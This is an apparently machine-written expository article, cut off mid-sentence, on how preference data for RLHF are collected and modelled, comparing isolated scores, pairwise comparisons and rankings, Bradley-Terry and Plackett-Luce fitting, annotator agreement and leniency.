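# Rating many model outputs together versus one at a time in preference data collection

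## Ways of showing model outputs and asking for judgments

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. It then writes fluently but may still not answer a user's question. Developers therefore add a later stage of training in which people judge the model's outputs. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference data are the recorded judgments of which outputs are better, or how good each one is. Developers also use these data to compare finished models.

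People can't read every output a model produces during training, so a second model has to score outputs in their place. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three steps that became standard. First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, higher for outputs the contractors would probably prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model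 close to its starting point, because a reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the contractors judged. OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

A small number of human judgments can affect a language model's training on far more outputs. In an early experiment of the same kind, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, collected 5,000 judgments of short continuations of book passages, then had the language model produce 2 million outputs for the reward model to score, or 400 for every human judgment. If annotators favor long answers, or lose patience after the third one, the reward model can learn that too, and the language model then trains on it. Researchers are therefore interested in the feedback format, which covers how many outputs an annotator sees at once and what kind of answer the researchers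 ask for.

### Three separate choices

Researchers collecting preference data have at least three largely independent decisions to make. Writers on the subject often compare ratings with rankings as if that were the only one.

One design choice is whether to show an annotator one output at a time, two, or a longer list. A batch is the set of outputs to one prompt that an annotator sees together, and K is its size.

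Another choice is whether to ask for a score or an order. An absolute rating places one output on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A relative judgment states that one output is better than another, or puts several in order. People confuse the two because both are often recorded as numbers. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a five-point scale on which 1 means that output A is much better than output B and 5 means the reverse. A 5 on this scale means only that B is much better than A, so it can look like a top score even when both outputs are wrong.

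How many outputs an annotator sees and what kind of answer they give are separate design choices. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, sorted existing interfaces by these two choices and found some awkward cases. One interface showed users four graphics animations together but asked for an absolute rating of each, on a three-step scale, of how close it came to what they were looking for. The paper also points out that any screen with several options invites comparison, whatever the question. A score given with the whole batch visible is therefore a different measurement from an isolated rating, which is given with no other output to the same prompt in view. Picking a favourite from a list amounts to a partial ranking that leaves the order of the other options open.

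| Answer | One output in view | Two in view | Three or more in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Isolated rating; thumbs up or down | A score for each, with both visible | A score for each, with the whole batch visible |
| Order | Not possible | Side-by-side comparison, with or without ties and degrees of preference | Best of the batch, or a list ranking from best to worst |
| Both | Not possible | A score for each, then the better one | A score for each, then a ranking; or a ranking with gaps of different sizes |

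The remaining choice, which would double the number of possible cells in the table, is whether to ask about quality as a whole or about separate items. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used legal tasks that came with itemised scoring sheets, or rubrics. Each rubric awards points for particular elements of structure, style and substance, and deducts points for faults such as invented facts. A lawyer who picks the better of two memos weighs all of that at once, along with whatever the rubric's designer failed to list.

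Experiments that change several of these choices at once are hard to interpret, and *JudgmentBench* is an example. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write answers at three intended levels of quality, then recruited 51 lawyers to judge them. On some tasks a lawyer scored three answers with a rubric, and on others the lawyer compared the three possible pairs. The pairwise comparisons matched the intended order much more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). But the two procedures differ in how many answers are judged at a time, whether the lawyer scores or orders them, and whether the judgment is itemised or overall. The result could come from the ease of comparing, from the weight that lawyers give to qualities no rubric lists, or from weak rubrics, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they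 cannot separate these explanations with their data.

### From the best of four to graded pairs

Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four outputs and asked for the best one, partly so that annotators could judge more than two outputs each time they read a prompt. They had tried asking for absolute numbers, but people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers.

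A year later, an overlapping team at OpenAI moved to pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Before reading each post, labelers (OpenAI's word for annotators) wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which brought out ambiguities that somebody who already knew the story would miss. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, running from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was. The team trained on these overall comparisons, but evaluated the finished models partly by having labelers score individual summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

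InstructGPT's labelers judged larger batches, of 4 to 9 outputs per prompt, first one at a time and then together. They saw each output alone beside the instruction and rated it from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether it failed to follow the instruction, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice, or expressed a moral judgment. After doing this for every output, they ranked the outputs on a separate page by sorting cards into columns from best to worst. The interface encouraged ties between outputs that seemed about equally good.

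The 1-to-7 scores count as isolated ratings because no other output was on the screen, although a labeler who reached the fifth output had just read four others. Labelers had also scored every output before they ranked them. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, which they split into pairs, with a batch of four outputs giving 6 pairs and a batch of nine giving 36. They also used scores and yes-or-no answers to describe how the finished models behaved.

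Even the overall ranking depended on OpenAI's instructions to labelers, which could change what counted as "best" without any change to the interface. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

Large batches did not become the norm. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, a labeler talked with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-step scale with no midpoint, which ruled out ties. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, picked one of two answers, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a label that also covered "unsure"). Meta chose pairs mainly because they allowed a greater variety of prompts, and it collected more than a million comparisons.

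### What developers collect now

Graded pairs are still the most common format, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Less is known about how the leading laboratories collect their own data. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had published all of its human preference data along with its collection method, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgments goes into the newest models. Public datasets show more about collection methods, though they may not be typical.

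NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is among the most carefully documented pairwise datasets. Three to five annotators judged each of its 40,476 pairs on a six-step scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Smaller projects vary this setup. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two personalised answers on a five-point scale that included "about the same". For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts had to pick one of two long research reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. *Users as Annotators* (2025) replaces hired annotators with chatbot users, who choose between two responses from different models.

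Meta has returned to something like the 2019 format. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries who picked the best of four responses. A few projects, including *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), collect both scores and comparisons of the same material.

AI judges have also brought back isolated scoring. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a language model scores each response on its own, from 1 to 5, for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset, however, consists of pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Choices from larger batches can also be converted into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which analyzes whether preference data rewards flattery, expands each four-way choice in Community Alignment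 into three pairs, the winner against each loser, turning 3,144 human decisions into 9,432 comparisons.

Pairs are thus close to a standard storage format, and a reader cannot tell from the preferred and rejected responses alone how anyone judged them. One pair may come from a person choosing between two answers, another from a ranking of nine answers, and another from scores a model gave to two answers separately. The description "trained on pairwise preferences" therefore does not specify the feedback format.

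### Four tests of a format

Researchers need a standard to call one format better than another, and they use at least four: agreement, validity, cost, and fit with how people will use the outputs.

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same judgment on the same items. It is the easiest of the four to compute, and so the one that papers most often report. It is also easy to misread across formats. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On Ziegler and colleagues' four-way choices, the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time. That looks worse until one allows for guessing, which yields 50% agreement on a forced choice between two and 25% on a choice among four. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, the figures are roughly 45% and 47%. (The tasks and the people differed as well, so this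 does not favour four-way choices either.)

Processing annotations after they are collected can raise measured agreement without improving the annotators' judgments. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily, of 0.89 out of 1. They calculated it after keeping only the three annotations per pair that agreed most and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. They name this filtering as one reason for the high figure. Their procedure may well produce good training data, but the 0.89 does not estimate how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

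A rating format can produce high agreement among annotators even when their judgments are not valid, meaning that they don't track the quality they are meant to measure. For example, if every annotator picks the longer answer, agreement is perfect, but a reward model trained on those judgments learns to measure length.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 human judgments. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". Labelers preferred their summaries even to ones written by people, probably in part because some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The researchers themselves considered the summaries fairly poor. For the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and tracked how often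 they agreed with the researchers. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement with the researchers is a more useful measure than agreement among labelers because the researchers had defined the task.

An annotator can also be consistent without measuring what was intended. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. All three could give the same answers again next week, so high consistency is only weak evidence that a measurement is right. Low consistency is still good evidence that something is wrong with it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content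 was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is also common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time.

Checking validity directly requires an outside standard of quality, and these are scarce. Yang and colleagues built one by instructing the AI model to write at different levels, but the better answers also tended to be longer. They then regenerated the weaker answers to reverse which was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. Assuming that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better answers was associated with length. This doesn't prove a bias, since thorough legal work may take more words, but it makes the 0.908 for pairs weaker evidence of validity than it first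 appears.

The cost is mostly annotators' time. In the same study, scoring one answer against a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, and comparing two answers took 1.92 minutes. At those rates, three answers to one task would take about 14 minutes to score individually and 6 minutes to compare in all three pairs. But the lawyers may have compared answers faster partly because they relied on shortcuts, such as favouring the longer answer, which would make their judgments less valid.

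Whether to rate outputs together or one at a time depends on how the ratings will be used. Relative judgments are enough to rank two models on a leaderboard, but a developer who wants to keep unsafe answers away from users needs to know whether each answer is acceptable, since even the best of four answers may be unsafe. The annotation platform in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) collects both kinds of judgment. Annotators first score each response separately on factual grounding, safety and format, then compare responses side by side for overall quality.

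The choice of outputs in a batch also matters. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 models everyday questions and checked which values the answers expressed. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that leaned toward traditional values, or none that leaned toward economic and physical security. Many of the people they surveyed preferred answers with these leanings. If those people had been shown a standard batch without such answers, they would still have picked a favourite, and the dataset would have recorded it as their preference.

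## What scores, pairs and rankings tell a reward model, and at what cost

A reward model is trained on annotators' recorded answers, such as a score of 5 out of 7, "B is better", or a ranking of six outputs. To turn these answers into one number per output, researchers assume that every output has a hidden quality, its reward, and that an annotator's answer is a noisy reading of it. They specify how probable each answer is, given the rewards, then adjust the reward model to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Each feedback format needs its own assumption about the noise, and that assumption determines much of what a reward model can learn from the format.

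### Four models of an annotator's answer

Scores have the simplest model: the annotator's score s equals the reward r plus a random error, and the errors follow a bell curve. The best-fitting rewards minimize the sum of the squared differences (r − s)², a method called squared-error regression. If three annotators score an output 4, 5 and 6, the best estimate of its reward is 5. Because this method uses the scores directly, an output that everyone scores 2 gets a reward near 2, even if every other output to the same prompt was worse. But the researcher has to assume that a 4 means the same thing from every annotator, and that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

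With pairs, only the difference between two rewards matters. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two items perceives the difference in quality plus a bell-curve error, and picks whichever item seems ahead. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a slightly different curve, which is now the usual choice for reward models:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

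When the rewards are equal, each output wins half the time. The better output wins 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes one way to derive the formula, in which the annotator perceives each output's reward with an error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed, bell-shaped distribution, and picks the output with the higher perceived reward. In training, the reward model's loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected), which shrinks as the preferred output's reward rises relative to the rejected one's.

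When a rater chooses the best of K outputs, the probability of choosing output i is exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K outputs. This formula is called the softmax, and with two outputs it is identical to Bradley–Terry. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model this way on four-way choices.

For a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model treats the annotator as making a series of best-of choices. They pick the best of all the outputs, then the best of what remains, and so on down the list. Suppose four outputs A, B, C and D have rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to about 11.48. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D has three factors:

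- A comes first out of four: 7.39 / 11.48 = 0.644
- B comes first out of the remaining three: 2.72 / 4.09 = 0.665
- C comes first out of the remaining two: 1 / 1.37 = 0.731

Their product, about 0.31, is the probability of the order A, B, C, D. Four outputs have 24 possible orders, so an annotator ranking at random would produce this one about 4% of the time. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has a probability of about 0.0008. Training on a ranking raises the probability of the order the annotator gave.

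Under this model, an annotator is always exp(1), or about 2.72, times as likely to pick A as B, regardless of which other outputs are on the screen. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and real annotators can violate it.

A ranking gives a reward model more to learn from than a single choice over the same outputs. In the robotics paper *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), an algorithm learned reward functions for a driving task and a lunar lander over 25 questions, and it learned faster from full rankings than from best-of choices. Rankings of three options worked as well as choices of the best from five. The number of possible answers would suggest roughly this result, since three options can be ranked in six ways and a best-of-five question has five answers.

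### The missing reward level

Subtracting 10 from each of the four rewards, which makes them −8, −9, −10 and −11, leaves the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D at 0.31, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor and that factor cancels in each fraction. The same cancellation happens with pairs and with best-of-K choices. A ranking of four excellent answers and a ranking of four dangerous ones can therefore produce the same training signal. No number of comparisons among those four outputs can show that all of them are bad, even if every annotator agrees on the order.

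Developers set the level by convention. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to the reward model so that the answers their labelers wrote scored 0 on average. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their model's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original language model's outputs. Both steps fix an average across prompts, but the comparisons leave the level undetermined for each prompt separately. Adding 3 to the score of every answer about taxes and subtracting 5 from the score of every poem would fit the comparisons equally well. A trained reward model still returns some level for each prompt, but that level comes from how the network happens to generalize.

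Comparing outputs for the same prompt doesn't determine the absolute level of their rewards. In principle, this is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning. Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt doesn't change which output is best or the best compromise between a high reward and staying close to the original model. The level matters when somebody compares a reward with a cutoff, for example to block unacceptable answers or to find prompts on which the language model does badly. Ratings collected alongside the comparisons can supply this level.

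Each output can be drawn as a dot and each comparison as a line between two dots. If the dots form separate groups with no lines between them, the comparisons give no information about which group is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) therefore assumes throughout that the lines connect all the items. A typical preference dataset breaks this assumption because the outputs for each prompt form a separate group.

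Annotators could link prompts by comparing answers to different ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends such comparisons for another reason. Two answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt, and larger differences are easier to judge correctly. The paper proves that cross-prompt comparisons improve annotation quality on average under a broad class of assumptions. But the proof can't show that people judge as carefully when comparing a tax answer with a poem, and many annotators would probably find the question odd.

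### How large is the gap?

Comparisons contain some information about how much better one output is than another, because annotators choose the better output more reliably when the gap is large. Bradley–Terry turns that reliability into a reward difference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that reliability is the wrong measure of the gap. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. Both preference rates are close to 100%, so Bradley–Terry assigns similar reward differences to the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice.

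Most datasets don't show how often annotators prefer one output to the other, because only one annotator judges each pair, once. If A wins its only comparison with B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. In practice the gap stays finite because the reward model shares its parameters across many prompts and training stops early, so the size of the gap depends partly on the training setup.

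Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the language model its developer would prefer. Training often improves some answers while making others worse. In one of their runs, the fit to preferences improved overall but became worse on 27% of the prompts they tracked. Suppose one candidate model fixes a dangerous error on one prompt, an improvement the developer values at 100, and another improves the style of the answers to two other prompts, which the developer values at 0.2 each. The second candidate wins on two of the three prompts, although the developer would much prefer the first.

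Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, then fit the difference in rewards to that amount by squared-error regression. They collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs from five labelers, who reported that naming an amount made each judgment roughly 6 to 10% slower. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had seen amounts in training. The theory also assumes that an answer worth $5 to an annotator is five times as valuable as one worth $1, and here the payments were hypothetical. The amounts still measure only the difference between two answers, so an annotator might offer the same small amount to replace an excellent answer with a slightly better one as to replace a terrible answer with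 a slightly less terrible one.

Graded pairs provide a rougher version of the same information. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the lead inside the penalty, −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected − m), so a clearly better answer needed a larger lead for the same penalty. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another method, which replaces the all-or-nothing label with a fraction, so a slight preference might count as 0.7 of a win. Neither has become standard. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, and according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most often keep the direction of a graded preference and discard its strength.

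### How many outputs to show for each prompt

An annotator has to read the prompt before judging any outputs, so showing four at a time, as Ziegler and colleagues did, reduces the time spent reading the prompt per output.

Suppose a prompt takes 60 seconds to read and each output takes 45. An annotator needs 150 seconds to read the prompt and two outputs, 240 seconds with four outputs, and 465 with nine. The number of pairs grows much faster than the reading time, because a ranking of K outputs implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

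A fairer measure of information is the bit, the amount gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A ranking of K outputs carries at most log₂(K!) bits, where K! is the number of possible orders. It reaches that maximum only if every order is equally likely beforehand and the annotator makes no random errors.

| Outputs per prompt (K) | Seconds per prompt | Implied pairs | Bits, at most | Prompts per hour | Implied pairs per hour | Bits per hour, at most |
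|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 240 | 6 | 4.6 | 15 | 90 | 69 |
| 9 | 465 | 36 | 18.5 | 7.7 | 279 | 143 |

An annotator who ranks nine outputs at a time produces almost 12 times as many pairs as one who compares two in the same time, but only about six times as many bits of information. The annotator also covers only a third as many prompts, so a developer who mostly needs variety in prompts could reasonably choose pairs, as Meta did for Llama 2.

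The example leaves out the time spent comparing outputs. Even with the most efficient method, ranking four outputs can take five comparisons, and ranking nine can take 19. If each comparison adds 20 seconds, the times for two, four and nine outputs rise to 170, 340 and 845 seconds, and the advantage of nine outputs over two falls from about six times to less than four. Each comparison yields at most one bit, so if comparing took far longer than reading, large batches would save almost no time.

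Shah and colleagues point out that noise also rises with the length of the list. An annotator who has to keep nine answers in mind may rank the middle ones almost at random, and the ranking then contains far less information than the 18.5 bits.

A similar trade-off arises in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses clips of behavior from simulated agents. Its method inserts each new clip into a ranked list by binary search, comparing it with the middle clip, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. As the list grows, each comparison produces more implied pairs, but placing a new clip takes more comparisons, so the same number of answers covers fewer clips. The method therefore limits the comparisons used for each list and builds several shorter lists.

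Measured annotation times support the idea that reading takes up much of an annotator's time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked and disliked and ticked reasons for each, the whole task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators already have to read closely and work out their reasons to choose, so recording those reasons adds little time. The study didn't vary the number of answers, so it doesn't measure how much time a third or fourth would add. When answers are long, each extra one adds a lot of reading, so sharing the prompt saves a smaller proportion of the time.

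### Why 36 pairs are not 36 judgments

A ranking of nine outputs implies 36 pairs, but the annotator did not make 36 separate judgments. If they placed A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. Each output also appears in eight pairs, so an annotator who misreads the best answer and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong from one mistake.

Ouyang and colleagues had rankings of four to nine outputs for about 33,000 prompts, which amounts to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training judgments at the expense of new ones. Each pair appeared only once, but each output appeared in up to eight pairs, and the model updated on it each time. This unintended repetition mattered because a reward model of that size tended to overfit when trained on the same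 data more than once.

The solution was to train on all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model scores each output once, and the training program uses those scores to compute a penalty for every pair, then averages the penalties to make one update. By Ouyang and colleagues' count, nine outputs take nine passes through the network this way instead of 36. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

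Averaging also stops long rankings from dominating. A prompt with nine outputs generates 36 pairs and a prompt with four generates 6, so without averaging the first would count six times as much. Averaging gives both prompts the same total weight, even though the longer ranking took nearly twice as long to produce in the invented example. Whether equal weight is right depends on how much additional reliable information the longer ranking contains, which neither the number of pairs nor the number of outputs measures.

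CH-Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that related pairs add little. They had a language model fix the disliked passages one at a time, and treated each revision as better than the version before it. This gave them 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated answers. By simple counting, their procedure was more than nine times faster per pair than ordinary choices, but they warn against counting that way. When they trained a model on a sample of 277 stepwise pairs, human judges' ratings gave it an Elo score of 1620. The model trained on all 1,303 pairs scored 1634, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

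How many independent comparisons does a ranking contain, then? *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an answer under Plackett–Luce: pairs that have no output in common are statistically independent. Four outputs split into two such pairs, and nine outputs into four with one left over. By this very conservative count, an hour of work in the invented example yields 24 independent comparisons with two outputs at a time, 30 with four and 31 with nine. Almost all of the apparent gain from going beyond four has disappeared. (The count is too harsh, because the remaining pairs do add some information.)

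Even this independence may not hold for people. Suppose an annotator ranks two copies of answer A and two copies of answer B. Plackett–Luce counts the ranking as two independent votes between A and B, but an annotator would notice the copies and put them next to each other. The paper says its savings from longer lists might be an artifact of this model.

### Fitting a ranking whole or in pieces

Splitting a ranking into pairs also changes its calculated probability. In the earlier example, the six pairs implied by the ranking A, B, C, D have score gaps of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Multiplying their Bradley–Terry probabilities gives 0.289, while Plackett–Luce gave 0.313 for the same ranking. The product is lower because six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of those form an order. The rest contain loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot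 produce. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes splitting as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting whole rankings with Plackett–Luce to splitting them into pairs and fitting those with Bradley–Terry, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. With enough data, both methods arrive at the correct rewards, but fitting whole rankings does so with less random error. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, it had the smaller error for both four and nine outputs, and its advantage was larger with nine.

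The result is a good reason to store preference data as the original rankings, which can be turned into pairs later, because shuffled pairs can't reliably be turned back into rankings. It is weaker evidence about which method would train a better language model. Zhu and colleagues assume that annotators follow Plackett–Luce exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features, while developers usually train the whole network. Their simulations used three features. The advantage is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data. With limited data, their bound on the error is worse for whole rankings, although they suspect that a tighter proof would remove the difference. Developers have used both approaches. The early Starling models, for example, trained on a Plackett–Luce penalty.

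More accurate rewards don't guarantee a better language model either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible outputs in which the estimated rewards converge, but always choosing the output with the highest estimate gives poor results however much data there is. This happens because outputs that rarely appear in the comparisons can get high estimates by chance. Lowering the estimated rewards of these rarely compared outputs solves the problem. So a large batch of similar outputs may be less useful than a smaller one that includes the kinds of output the language model will later try.

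### When comparing beats scoring

Scores are not necessarily as informative as direct comparisons, even though two scores show which output is rated higher and by how much. Under the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information, so a comparison computed from two scores cannot contain more information than the scores themselves. This limit doesn't apply to comparisons that raters make directly, because those are separate data.

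Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, show that the argument fails where it assumes that a comparison derived from two scores has the same errors as a direct one. They tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid crowdsourcing site. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned them to score items or compare them. In the 2015 version of the results, direct comparisons of the areas of circles were wrong 6% of the time, against 17% for comparisons derived from scores. The figures were 13% and 17% for people's ages, 20% and 29% for the pitch of piano notes, and 40% and 42% for the number of spelling mistakes in a text. For advertising taglines, which have no correct answer, workers disagreed on slightly more of the direct comparisons (44%) than the derived ones (42%).

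Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, though the workers who compared items gave half as many answers as the scorers. The exact sizes of the gaps may be unreliable, because the 2014 paper reported an error of 46% for the derived comparisons of distances between cities, while the 2015 paper reported 20%.

Direct comparisons are therefore often less noisy, but each one yields at most a single bit. To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues asked how accurately the best possible method could estimate the quality of d items from n answers in the worst case. If annotators score every item equally often, the average squared error per item is

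d × σ_c² / n

where σ_c is the typical size of a scoring error. This is ordinary averaging, since each item receives n/d scores. If annotators compare every pair equally often under Thurstone's model, the error is a constant times d × σ² / n, where σ is the noise in a comparison. The constant depends on how widely the items vary in quality relative to σ, and does not depend on d or n. So once there is enough data for the formulas to apply, collecting more of it never changes which format is better. Only the noise levels and the spread of quality matter.

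The spread matters because comparisons are most informative when the result is in doubt. Once everyone can see that A is better, another vote for A adds almost no information about how much better it is. Under Thurstone's model, a comparison of two equally good items carries about 64% of the information that a direct measurement of their difference would carry with the same noise. This falls to 13% if the items are two standard deviations of the noise apart, and to under 2% at three.

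The theory doesn't establish exactly when comparing outputs becomes better than scoring them, because Shah and colleagues could only find upper and lower limits for the constant that sets this threshold. With σ set to 1 and qualities ranging from −1 to 1, their 2014 formula gives limits of about 0.00002 and 10,000. Their 2015 simulations gave a much narrower range, with constants between 0 and 9, but they used simulated data that fit the model.

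The researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates for city distances, with an average squared error of 0.168 against 0.330 for scores, and for piano notes, with 0.444 against 0.508. Scores were slightly more accurate on spelling mistakes, with 0.350 against 0.358 for comparisons. This was the task where comparing had reduced the noise least, so the pattern fits the theory. Comparisons were better at putting items in the right order on all three tasks.

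The 2014 paper recommends trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing. This is sensible for piano notes but harder for chatbot answers, which rarely have a known true quality. The paper's scoring model favors scores by leaving out harsh and lenient annotators, since averaging one harsh annotator's scores won't remove the harshness. Its comparison model favors comparisons by treating every error as random, which leaves out any preference that all annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, that would remain however many comparisons were collected.

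Shah and colleagues extended the analysis to picking the best of several items and found that the size of the set also changes only the constant. They limit this result to small sets and say that finding the best set size would need a more detailed model of how noise grows with the number of items.

Finally, the contest covers relative quality only, since both papers fix the average quality of the items at zero.

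## Rating outputs one at a time

An annotator rating an answer out of 7 reads it, compares their impression of it with a remembered standard, and chooses the number that seems to fit. Each step can go wrong. A hurried reader may miss an invented fact. Two careful readers may notice the same faults but have different ideas of what a decent answer looks like. Even if they share a standard, they may use the scale differently, for example if one of them never gives a 7.

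### A model of one score

The simplest model of a score, the output's reward plus a random error, lumps all these problems together. A more realistic model separates them:

score = m + b + s × q + c × p + e

Here m is the middle of the scale, and q is how far the output's quality lies above or below average. The annotator's leniency is b, and s is how widely they spread their scores. p is how far the previous item's score was above or below the annotator's usual score, and c, the carry-over, is the share of that difference that is added to the current score. The noise, e, covers everything else. The annotator then rounds the result to a point on the scale.

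On a scale from 1 to 7, m is 4. If we ignore carry-over, noise and rounding, a lenient annotator who uses a narrow part of the scale (b = 1, s = 0.5) gives 5.5 to an output one point better than average and 4.5 to an output one point worse than average. A strict annotator who uses the whole scale (b = −1, s = 1.5) gives the same outputs 4.5 and 1.5. Both annotators put the outputs in the same order, but the strict annotator's gap is three times as large, so their opinion counts three times as much in an average.

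Differences in leniency distort comparisons more when annotators score different outputs. Suppose model P gives a better answer than model Q to every prompt. A strict annotator gives P's answers a 4 and Q's a 3, and a lenient one gives them a 6 and a 5. If each annotator scores half of each model's answers, P averages 5 and Q averages 4. But if the strict annotator happens to score eight of P's ten answers and two of Q's, and the lenient annotator scores the rest, P averages 4.4 and Q averages 4.6. Q looks better, although both annotators would score P higher on every prompt. Collecting more answers wouldn't fix this if the split stayed the same.

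Differences in leniency can be very large. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied the people who rate web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. After adjustment for session length, individual judges' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79 on a 100-point scale, and the middle half of the judges spanned 13 points. Two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. Some of the range may reflect differences in the pages, since judges in different countries rated different ones. The judges varied this much even though they had been trained, had read tens of pages of guidelines and had passed a test.

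Psychometricians estimate leniency and quality together with the many-facet Rasch model. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to 1,600 machine-written news summaries, which eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For any two neighboring scores, the model assumes

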